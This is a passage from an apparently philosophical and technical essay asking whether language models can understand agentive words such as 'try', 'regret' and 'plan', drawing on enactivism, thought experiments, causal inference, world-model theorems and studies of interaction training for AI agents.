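On this view, trying is fundamentally what a living thing does to stay alive, so a speaker without such needs has nothing to try for. This rules out both text-only models and chatbots with interaction training. Birhane and McGann compare talking to a chatbot with exploring a video game that generates new landscape whenever the player reaches the edge, so that the player never leaves the game. Their example of a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 that loses coherence is now dated, but the comparison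 doesn't depend on it, because a player could never leave a perfectly coherent game of this kind either.

The three conditions may well describe what human speakers do, but it is less clear that a listener has to meet them to know what "try" means. Birhane and McGann say that the simplest genuine linguistic activity looks like our exchanges with babies who can't talk yet, or even with pets. But a baby, like the toddler on the way to the stairs, can have a body and something at stake without grasping the words. To show that the conditions are necessary to grasp "try", an enactivist would have to name something about the word that a reader without needs would get wrong.

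In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turned the conditions into three criteria that an engineer could check. Chatbots that remember nothing between conversations fail all three. Six existing systems pass, because Chen and Chen accept simulated bodies. In one of these systems, four language-model agents talk, threaten and bargain over electrical power. Each agent loses some power every turn, and any agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently.

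If this counts as precariousness, developers can supply it by giving a language model a number that runs down. The model would then have a reason to bargain, but it would understand the word "try" no better than before. An enactivist would probably answer that such a number isn't precariousness, because the model doesn't need power to stay intact, whereas a starving animal's body breaks down. That is a fair reply, but it means that no amount of practice on websites could meet the enactive requirement. Premise 4, that interaction supplies what is missing, would then be false of nearly all the interaction training that developers do.

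Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence requires motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, but that none of these requires a body. They say that all except prediction require a connection between symbols and the world, and that understanding causes also requires acting and seeing what happens. They imagine a program on a server that browses the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell software, see which products nobody buys, and change its plans.

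Ma and Narayanan are writing about intelligence, not the meanings of words, but such a program would also have experience relevant to the word "try". Its attempts would succeed or fail for reasons outside itself, and it would have to tell success from failure. It may not need this experience to grasp the word, though. They argue that a pure predictor can't have goals because it ranks nothing as better or worse, but a reader can know how somebody else ranks things. Someone who doesn't care about chess can still learn that players try to trap the king and hate to lose their queen.

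### Weather Watchers and pure thinkers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground. They perceive the weather and have thoughts, feelings and desires about it. They can't move, and unlike Dummett's intelligent trees, which talk to one another, they can't communicate. They have no disposition to behave in any way. Strawson uses them to argue against theories that tie the mind to behavior.

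In a 2023 lecture on whether thought requires sensory grounding, David Chalmers describes a pure thinker, a being that has no senses but can reason about mathematics and reflect on its own thoughts. He thinks such a being is possible, so a language model's lack of senses doesn't show by itself that it can't think.

Could either of them have the idea that English speakers express with "try"?

| What having the idea takes | Weather Watcher | Pure thinker |
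|---|---|---|
| The right connections between ideas | can have it | can have it |
| Connections that extend to action | can't | can, if deciding to attempt a proof counts as action |
| Beliefs that make actions succeed | can't, because it never acts on its beliefs | can, on the same condition |
| States with the right job | can, if learning selects states that predict well | can, if learning selects states that lead to proofs |
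| A word shared with a community | has no words | has no words, unless someone gives it some |
| A living body that acts to keep going | can't | can't |

Suppose a pure thinker, one with no body, looks for a proof, gets stuck, and starts again from a different assumption. It has tried one approach and chosen another, and the second attempt came later than the first. So a body doesn't seem necessary for the idea of trying. An enactivist has to say either that no such thinker could exist or that it wasn't really trying. But the pure thinker is still an agent, at least in its thinking, so this example can't show that someone could have the idea of trying without being an agent.

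Weather Watchers can understand "trying". Like Price's angels, they could get the idea by watching others, and they also know what it is to want something, such as sunshine. Suppose the wind blows a bird back from its nest, so it comes in lower, and then from the other side. A Weather Watcher could surely work out that the bird wants to reach the nest and keeps changing course for that reason, which is most of what "trying" means.

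The Weather Watcher might think that the bird's desire moves the bird as the wind moves a leaf, and miss that the bird is *doing* something. Acting is different from merely being moved by a desire, as Donald Davidson illustrated with a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. This thought so unnerves the climber that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose. Someone who thought of trying simply as movement caused by a desire would get this case wrong.

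But a good observer could notice the difference. If the nervous climber's glove froze to the rope, his shaking wouldn't make him look for a knife, whereas a man who meant to drop his partner might well reach for one. People trying to do something switch methods when the first one fails and stop when they have what they wanted. A Weather Watcher could learn this by watching, and a reader could learn it from stories about climbers. So it seems possible to grasp "try" without acting.

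It is harder to say whether someone could grasp words for action without ever *wanting* anything. The Weather Watchers have desires, and a text-only model, as far as anyone knows, has none. Perhaps the Weather Watchers understand the bird only because they can compare its desire with their own. People who have never wanted a cigarette understand smokers who do, but they have wanted other things, as every human being has. None of the theories can settle this in advance. If there is a way to find out, it is to test whether systems without desires of their own use these words correctly in new situations.

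### What it is like to try

In 1890 William James described what can happen when a patient has lost all feeling in an arm. A doctor asks the patient to close his eyes and raise his hand, but holds the hand down. When the patient opens his eyes, he is astonished to see that it hasn't moved. He had experienced trying and assumed he had succeeded.

Someone who had never felt anything of the sort could still learn from this report that a person can try to move without moving, that trying usually comes with an expectation of success, and that people rely on sensations from their limbs to tell whether they have succeeded. A system could use this to predict what such patients will say and to design a safer kitchen for them.

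Regret works much the same way. People regret things they did or failed to do, and are disappointed by things that happened to them. A farmer whose hay gets wet may be disappointed by the rain and also regret cutting the hay that morning. A Weather Watcher can be disappointed by rain too, but it has nothing to regret, because it could never have done otherwise. A reader who feels neither emotion could still learn this distinction, and learn that regret tends to be worse after a near miss.

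The usual comparison for such a reader is Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. She knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Some philosophers conclude that only people who have seen red can have a certain concept of it. Even if they are right, Mary could use the ordinary word "red" before she left the room, and she knew that ripe tomatoes are red. Similarly, there might be a concept of regret that only people who have felt regret can have. A reader without that concept would lack an experience but could still use the word "regret".

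For the same reason, good use of such words doesn't show that the user feels anything. Suppose a chatbot deletes the wrong file and writes "I really regret that". How much should this change anyone's mind? In terms of odds,

odds that it feels regret, after reading the sentence = odds before × (probability of the sentence if it does ÷ probability of the sentence if it doesn't)

The chatbot learned from text by millions of people who apologized for their mistakes, so it would probably write the sentence in either case. The ratio is then close to 1, and the odds hardly change. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test to avoid this problem. Developers would train a system without anything people have written about inner experience, then see whether it came up with such ideas by itself. Today's leading chatbots can't take this test because they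 were trained on such writing. For the same reason, a chatbot that says it has no feelings may also be repeating what it learned in training.

Training on action doesn't settle the matter either. In machine learning, "regret" is the difference between what the best option would have earned and what the program's choices earned. Suppose one slot machine pays out £1 on 60% of plays and another on 40%. A program that plays the worse machine 50 times has an expected regret of 50 × (0.6 − 0.4) × £1, which is £10. Some poker programs work out after each hand how much more they would have won with every other move, and then more often choose the moves they "regret" not making. This makes the program less likely to repeat a mistake, roughly as regret does for people. Hardly anyone thinks the program feels bad about its last hand, and the calculation doesn't require it to.

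People can also act on information they don't consciously experience. A patient known as D.F., whose brain had been damaged by carbon monoxide, couldn't say whether a slot was vertical or horizontal, but she turned a card to the right angle when she had to post it through the slot. Her case shows that successful action is poor evidence of the particular experience that would normally guide it. It doesn't show that an agent could lack experience entirely, because D.F. was conscious.

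### Agency as an indicator of consciousness

Since neither words nor actions are enough, some researchers look at how a system works inside. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed fourteen indicators of consciousness in AI systems, most based on scientific theories of consciousness in humans. They assumed for the sake of argument that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. On that assumption, a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no single indicator is proof.

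Two of the fourteen indicators are about acting. A system has the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs to pursue goals, especially if it can balance competing goals. It has the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs change its inputs and uses this model to perceive or to control what it does. For example, when you move your eyes, the room seems to stay still because your brain allows for the movement, but if you gently push the side of one eyeball with a finger, the room seems to jump. The definition doesn't require a biological body, so a simulated animal with a simulated body could have both indicators.

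A text-only model lacks the agency indicator, since its predictions don't affect what it encounters in training. Reinforcement learning provides at least part of it. On this approach, interaction training makes a model a somewhat better candidate for consciousness, but the same is true of the poker program's agency, so a single indicator is weak evidence. On views that tie consciousness to life, agency makes neither a better candidate. If Weather Watchers are possible, a creature can have a rich conscious life without being an agent.

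According to Premise 3, a system that doesn't act lacks the experience of acting. This isn't quite true even of people. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated part of the parietal cortex, some patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, foot or lips. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. These patients had been moving all their lives, so they can't tell us whether a creature that had never acted could feel the same. But the experience evidently depends on brain activity at the time, not on whether any action takes place. If a text-only model has no experience of trying, the reason may be that it has no experiences at all, and teaching it to act would not necessarily change that.

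## What a model that only predicts can learn about acting

Acting gives a learner evidence that watching may not provide, whether or not it also brings any experience. This is the most technical argument for premise 4, that interaction supplies what text leaves out. Like the barometer needle example, it depends on the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen.

### Seeing a taxi and sending one

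Suppose 200 people travel to a station, some by taxi and some on foot. A learner records how each person travelled and who missed the train, but not who set off late. The full facts are as follows.

| | Took a taxi | Walked |
|---|---|---|
| Set off late | 80 people, 32 missed the train | 20 people, 16 missed it |
| Set off in good time | 20 people, none missed it | 80 people, 8 missed it |
| What the learner sees | 100 people, 32 missed it | 100 people, 24 missed it |

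P(y|x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happens to be true. Here P(miss | taxi) is 0.32 and P(miss | walk) is 0.24, so a person seen in a taxi is more likely to miss the train than a person seen on foot. People who are late take taxis because taxis are faster, so the difference doesn't mean that people should walk.

To find out what taxis do, one has to ask what would happen if somebody *put* people in them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the standard notation do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable to the value x. If somebody sent all 200 travellers by taxi, half of them would still be late, so

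P(miss | do(taxi)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20

P(miss | do(walk)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Let z be the hidden common cause, which here is whether the traveller set off late. The two kinds of probability then differ only in their last factor:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) × P(z|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z) × P(z)

where Σ adds up the results for each value of z. Seeing a person in a taxi raises the probability that they are late from 50% to 80%. Sending them by taxi leaves it at 50%.

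The learner has only the bottom row of the table, and can't calculate the second kind of probability from it. The same totals would fit a town where nobody is ever late and taxis really are slower, and data on another million travellers would not distinguish the two towns. An agent could soon tell them apart by tossing a coin to decide who takes a taxi and who walks. The learner could do this just as well with someone else's results from such an experiment, or with a record of who had set off late, which people often provide when they write ("I was late, so I took a taxi"). Whether the idea of a cause comes from acting, as the agency theory holds, is a separate question.

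### The prize and the frog

A different problem arises when a model that has learned by watching starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so half read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize".

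As a predictor, the model can't be improved. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. Now let the model choose. It picks box 1, say, because the expert did so half the time, and then it predicts what will be inside exactly as before:

P(prize | box 1) = 1

It is certain of a prize that it has an even chance of getting. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model's own choice is evidence of nothing. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and the remedy is to treat the model's output as an intervention:

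P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The first product covers the case where the prize is in box 1, and the second covers box 2. The zero in the second product is the probability of finding a prize in the wrong box. The expert never opened a wrong box, so the records contain no frogs, and the model has to get the zero from somewhere else. It also has to know what causes what, because if opening a box put the prize into it, the model would have been right to be certain.

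Feedback doesn't always correct errors quickly. A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert knows which is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and wins nothing. We can use these figures to calculate the probability it should assign to machine 3 being the best.

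| | Own play counted as evidence | Own play counted as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After machine 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the model loses but ends up more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start. When Ortega and colleagues simulated twenty plays, the model ended up mostly repeating a wrong machine in two of the three runs that counted its plays as evidence. It ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs that counted its plays as interventions. People seem to have a safeguard against mistaking their own actions for evidence. The brain's motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

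*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without having the information to identify who wrote it. Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people who name an author in writing usually know who it is. A bigger model trained on more text of the same sort would do the same, because it would still be predicting those writers correctly.

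They also describe a related problem about the future. In a simple game, a player lays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the other two are. A first diamond followed by any heart loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds. But a model trained on players who choose at random learns that a first diamond leads to a win only one time in four, because most of those players later lay a heart, and that two thirds of the winners began with a heart. If its developers ask it to play like a winner, it leads with a heart two times in three, even though it would play two more diamonds and win if it led with a diamond.

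This case is more relevant to agentive meaning than the frog, because planning involves relying on one's own later choices, and this model relies on the choices of people who play badly. But neither problem shows that a model hasn't learned what "guess" or "plan" means, since a person can explain what a guess is and then forget that they were guessing.

Neither problem comes from prediction alone. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion hardly matters when the observations are informative enough. Suppose some of the records read "He had no idea where the prize was and opened box 1." Half of those records would end with a frog. A model trained on them could correctly predict the result of its own choice, as long as it represented itself as someone who didn't know where the prize was. The delusion arises because the experts knew more than the records show. Douglas and colleagues prove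 that retraining a model on its own actions reduces both problems, but better records would help too.

### Other people's experiments

A record of an expert's actions is more useful when the expert has to find things out than when it already knows them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on records of this kind. Each record involved five variables, A to E, whose effects on one another differed from record to record. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected. Then it was asked to make one of them as large as possible, and it set whichever variable would do this best. The network learned only to predict the expert's next action.

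In the training records, changing D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act on new systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network tested the variables one after another, used the link that was absent from its training, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the ideal ones better than four simpler rules did, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, where a cue showed which five mattered, it tested only those five, even in combinations that were new to it.

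So the network had learned, without acting, how to find something out. It did have to act during the test, because watching was not enough in a new system.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text. The task was to pick the odd one out among several objects when only one kind of difference counted, either color, shape or texture. The model could first experiment by changing a feature of an object, picking an object up and finding out whether the choice was right. In the four worked examples in its prompt, only two of the kinds ever counted, such as color and shape. The model could then solve puzzles in which the third kind, here texture, counted, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

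This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a text-only model can't acquire a strategy for acting. The experiments were small, with a handful of variables and no feedback loops among them, and Lampinen and colleagues expect that training that involves acting will usually give more robust results. They attribute the model's success to learning from interventions that others made. Similarly, a pharmacist who reads a report of a drug trial learns what happens when doctors *give* people the drug, even though she gave it to nobody. The internet is full of interventions and their results, from laboratory reports to programmers' accounts of debugging.

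Texts also show people being corrected. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, studied what a model can learn from such corrections, using routes across a 20-by-20 grid. A route earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for each step and 20 for each entry into a hazardous cell. The novice didn't know where the hazards were and headed straight for the goal. Once it had spent two moves in a row among hazards, an expert who knew their locations took over. Some models learned from the expert's routes alone, and others from the corrected routes of novices.

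When the researchers started the models in a hazardous cell, those trained on experts failed to produce a valid route, because experts never enter such cells. The models trained on corrections sometimes found the best route, and more often a valid one. But they were much worse at avoiding hazards in the first place, presumably because half of their training data showed someone walking into hazards, with nothing to distinguish it from the other half.

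When only 500 of 100,000 training routes came from experts, models almost never found the best route around hazards unless the data marked who was moving. With those markers, they found it about 30% of the time if the prompt asked for the expert. Models also learned more from corrections than from uncorrected novice routes when expert routes made up no more than 5% of the data. Like the missing frog, this suggests that a model can learn a good deal about acting from others if the record shows who knew what. Ordinary text often does. On a programming forum, for example, a beginner will write "I'm new to this" and somebody will reply "Don't do it that way."

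### What a capable agent must know

Two theorems may seem to support premise 4, since they prove that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model.

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, such as a doctor judging a patient's risk. The decision must not affect the facts it is about, and the best decision must depend on how probable those facts are. Interventions then change the agent's surroundings. For example, the doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a new drug, and knows this but can't retrain there. For almost all such problems, if an agent decides optimally under every possible mixture of interventions on the separate variables, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence the outcome, with their probabilities. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction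 is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

No real doctor could cope with *every* change, so the condition is very strong. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to need only part of the causal model.

The second theorem covers agents that pursue goals over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a world with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, in which the chances of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions and can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at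 most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door that opens on half of all pushes and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a robot can succeed either by getting a door open on more than 30 of 100 pushes or by getting it open on at most 30. A capable robot chooses whichever is more likely. An observer who varies the number and notes where the robot switches goals can estimate how often the door opens, without looking inside the robot. Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal must be reached in the very next step, an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from even a perfect agent's choices. This doesn't mean that next-token predictors lack a world model, because the result is about agents that choose actions to reach goals, and a predictor's output is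 itself a set of probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world or choose partly at random. It also shows that somewhat less capable agents must contain a world model.

Neither theorem implies that the agent learned its model by acting. Anyone who can get from any street in London to any other, whichever roads are closed, must know how the streets connect, but they could have learned this from a map. Richens and Everitt state that their result holds however the agent was trained. They do require that the causal relations can be worked out from the training data, so it still matters what the data contain. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has what it needs to find good decisions. An agent that could get such a model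 from text would therefore have, in principle, the basis for acting well.

For example, Richens and colleagues trained their test agent on records of randomly chosen moves. With longer records, the agent could handle longer goals, and the model that the researchers extracted from its choices became more accurate. Random moves are particularly good data because, as with the coin toss for the taxis, no hidden reason lies behind them. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem is even weaker evidence about whether the agent understands the word "plan".

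### Two kittens in a carousel

Experiments on animals can test whether a learner has to move. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on pairs of kittens raised in the dark. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a mechanism transferred its movements to a small gondola carrying the other, so that both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked later avoided a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over an apparent drop, but those that had been carried did not. Held and Hein concluded that passive viewing is not enough for normal vision to develop.

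*Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) reviews later doubts about the kitten experiment. The passenger kittens may have seen the drop as well as the walkers did, but not learned to connect what they saw with moving their legs. A later team repeated the experiment with some kittens that could control the cart carrying them and others that sat still in front of moving toy cars. Both groups responded properly to the cliff, and the team concluded that attention matters more than walking. However, all the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so none of them was completely passive.

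A more recent study put pairs of mice on large rolling balls in front of screens. One mouse's steps controlled both displays and both balls, and vision developed poorly in the other mouse's brain. But the second mouse could still move on its own, and those movements had no regular connection with what it saw. Misleading feedback, rather than a lack of control, may have caused its problem.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove this flaw with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each person held a device that vibrated according to its distance from an object. One member of the pair moved the devices from side to side, while the other's hand went along. They had to say which of two objects was wider. The study found no evidence that controlling the movement affected perception, although several participants said they relied on strategies other than perceiving the objects in space.

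So the famous result is less clear than it looks. If the passengers' problem was connecting sight with movement, a text-trained model installed in a robot might have a similar problem. It could describe exactly what a drop is and still steer the robot over the edge. That would be a serious fault, but it would hardly show that the model had misunderstood the word "drop".

### Acting to avoid surprise

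Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perceiving and acting as parts of one process. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, presents it with two formulas. The first describes perception:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o|s)]

Q(s) is what the agent now believes about the state of the world, P(s) is what it believed before, and D measures how far apart they are. The last term is how well the new beliefs predict the observation o, averaged over those beliefs. The agent perceives by keeping F low, which means explaining what it observes while changing its mind no more than necessary. The second formula scores a plan π:

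G(π) = −(expected gain in information) − E[ln P(o|C)]

C stands for the observations the agent prefers. Lower scores are better, and a plan scores low if it will probably answer an open question or lead to preferred observations. If there were a keyhole, an agent in front of the two boxes would look through it before choosing.

In 2024 Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues used this theory to argue that generative AI lacks something essential to understanding. A living thing must use its model to predict and control what its own actions will make it sense, so everything it does tests the model, whereas language models learn passively.

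Like acting, text-only training tests a model's predictions, in this case against each next token, but the model can't choose the tests. An agent that is unsure about a particular door can push it, while a text-only model depends on somebody having written about such doors. This is a good reason to expect agents to learn faster, and to learn things that nobody has recorded, but a weaker reason to think that a text-only model can't understand the word "push".

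Wen's own proposal relies on passive learning. He wants to use language models as the world model inside an active-inference agent, which would add preferences and choose actions. If that works, predicting text can provide much of the knowledge such an agent needs, though not its preferences.

### "I'm hungry"

Some of the things people say about themselves depend on what they want. *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, a post by Viteri on the forum LessWrong, argues that how an AI system is trained matters more than what it is made of, and imagines a system with something like a human childhood. Steven Byrnes, a critic, asked in the comments what would happen if a network learned to predict a video of family life. In his example, when the mother begins "How are", the network would finish her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It would produce "I'm hungry" in situations where other people would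 be hungry, never because it was hungry itself. If its developers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would quickly learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help it predict the video.

However, if the mother recharged the machine whenever its battery ran low, a low-battery signal would help predict what she does, and the network would learn to use it. Even then, it would use the signal only to predict her actions, not to ask her for anything.

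Viteri answered that one could divide the model's text into observations, internal states and actions, train it on the observations, and expect it to choose actions that make its surroundings easier to predict. Byrnes replied with an example in which an A in the training data is followed 99.9% of the time by a B and ten random characters, and otherwise by a long row of Cs. A system that chose its output to make the future predictable would choose C, but a next-token predictor gives B a probability of 99.9%. Viteri agreed that a pure predictor would do this, and explained that he had a different kind of training in mind. That kind is interaction training, so Byrnes's objection to text-only models still stands.

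The objection affects a narrow class of sentences, those in the first person and present tense that are true only if the speaker is in the right state. To predict when people say "I'm hungry", a model has to capture that the speaker is the hungry one, that food will help, and that someone who has just had lunch is unlikely to say it. Those facts make up most of the sentence's meaning, but the model can't use the sentence to report a state of its own. The same is true of "I'm tired", "I want to stop" and "I'm trying to open it". The objection doesn't affect "She was hungry", or "I was crossing the road" in a witness statement.

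A text-only model can make only some announcements come true. "I'll open the door" is empty if the speaker can't affect any doors. But when the model writes "I'll give two reasons", two reasons usually follow, because they usually do in the texts it learned from. The model's own output makes the sentence true, much as a person's actions make a promise true, although the person has normally decided on the two reasons first and the model may only be continuing what it has already written. "I'm trying" is harder to make true in this way. The speaker must be working toward a goal at the time, and the sentence is a report only if the speaker produces it because of that goal and not just because people in similar situations tend to say it.

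## What training on interaction changes in a language model

"I'm trying" can be true only if the speaker has a goal. Developers now give language models something like goals by rewarding them for finishing tasks. According to premise 4, such training also supplies the meaning that text leaves out.

### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by reinforcement learning pioneers Silver and Sutton, makes the best-known case for learning by acting. It argues that useful human text is running low and that future systems will learn mostly from data they produce by acting. Its main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software.

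Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning for years, act through software and instruments as well as in conversation, and plan by predicting the effects of their own actions. They also want rewards to come from the results of those actions. At present, an expert often judges a model's cake recipe by reading it, whereas Silver and Sutton would base the reward on feedback from someone who has eaten the cake.

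A system that only imitates people inherits their mistakes. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and Silver and Sutton point out that people got past such ideas by testing them against the world. This is a good argument about physics, but it doesn't apply to the meaning of "until", which depends on how English speakers use the word. They can't all be wrong about that meaning in the way they could all be wrong about why apples fall. If a system adopted a meaning it had found better by experiment, it would no longer be using the word as English speakers do.

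Sutton went further in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. Language models, he said, can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. But people often write down what happened. A traveller who writes "I clicked Search and" will probably go on to report what the website did, so a model that predicts the rest of the sentence is predicting a result, if only at second hand. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes this point more generally. Depending on what comes first in the text, next-token prediction can teach a model any of these:

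- P(action | situation), or what somebody would do;
- P(result | situation, action), or what would come of it;
- P(action | situation, result), or what somebody must have done.

Patel replied to Sutton that imitating text gives a model a reasonable first idea of how to approach a problem. The model then gets some answers right, and training on experience can build on those. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say, and without a right answer it can't have a first idea of what the answer is. He also thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel brought up seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that no hunter could work it out alone, so everyone has to start by copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and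 error.

He may be right about intelligence in general. But the seal hunter is a better comparison for learning words, because a squirrel would never learn the English past tense by trial and error alone.

In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The comparison omits that a model's guess in text-only training has no effect on which token comes next, and this is what matters for premise 4.

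By the summer of 2026, Sutton had cofounded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls artificially generated training data "a big mistake" because any simulator is tiny compared with the world. He also complains that a language model's parameters never change while people are using it. Yet he grants that prior knowledge can help and is compatible in principle with learning. The remaining dispute is mostly practical. The leading models of late 2026 follow Patel's route, with text first and reinforcement learning afterwards. They perform very well, which is some evidence against the view that text is the wrong place to start. But nobody can tell whether it is the best place to start without an equally capable system that began with no text.

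### Three ways to learn to book a flight

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains a method that falls between imitating experts and learning from rewards. Its example is a model learning to book flights on an airline's website. The model receives each page as text and responds with an action, such as typing a date or clicking a button.

For imitation, software records an expert's bookings as pairs of a page s and an action a. Training then reduces the loss

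L(imitation) = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action on page i. This is the same penalty as in text-only training, applied to clicks instead of words. The model does nothing during training, so it never finds out where a different click would have led. An expert doesn't ask to fly home before flying out, and the recordings therefore contain no error message about it. Suppose the trained model goes wrong on 5% of steps. It will get through a twenty-step booking without a slip only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and after the first slip it is probably on a page that the expert never saw.

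With reinforcement learning, the model makes the bookings itself and earns a reward, say 1 for the right ticket and 0 for anything else. Zhang and colleagues use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training makes the actions in the better-than-average attempts more likely. But websites seldom supply the reward. A site can accept a form with the passenger's name misspelled and show no sign of the mistake on the next page.

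The other difficulty is getting started. If every attempt at a task fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds 0.8% of the time will have both successes and failures on only about 6% of tasks, while one that succeeds half the time will have both on 99%. Patel's reply is based on this arithmetic.

Early experience needs no reward. At each page in the expert's recordings, the model proposes several actions of its own, and software carries them out and saves the page that follows each one. The model might enter an impossible date, for example, and get an error message. It then learns to predict these results:

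L(next state) = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

Here s′ is the page that followed when the model took action a on page s. Afterwards the model trains on the expert's actions as before. In a second version, which Zhang and colleagues call self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action with those of the expert's and explains why the expert's action was better. When booking a flight, for example, it might write that the cheaper flight lands after the meeting has started. Training then teaches it to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

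Because the pages are text, the next-state loss is ordinary next-token prediction. The only difference is that the text results from the model's own action.

### Eight environments

Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. The table gives the results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. The numbers are percentages of tasks completed, except for the search questions, where they measure how much the answer overlaps with the correct one.

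| Environment | Before training | Imitation | Next states, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Planning a trip (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCLv3) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tools in several fields (Tau-Bench) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
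| Search questions (SearchQA) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions of early experience beat imitation in every environment and with all three models, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. These gains are much smaller than the gains from imitating experts. Averaged over the eight rows, imitation raised this model's score by about 29 points, and early experience added another 5 to 7.

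Three of the environments also have an unfamiliar version, such as a new set of household tasks or a tool that has gone missing.

| Unfamiliar version | Before training | Imitation | Next states, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Using software tools | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Search questions | 37.0 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

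The result on household tasks is the most impressive. When the tasks changed, the model that had only imitated experts lost 17 points, while the model that had also learned from early experience what its own actions lead to lost 8. With the software tools, performance nearly collapsed, and early experience helped very little.

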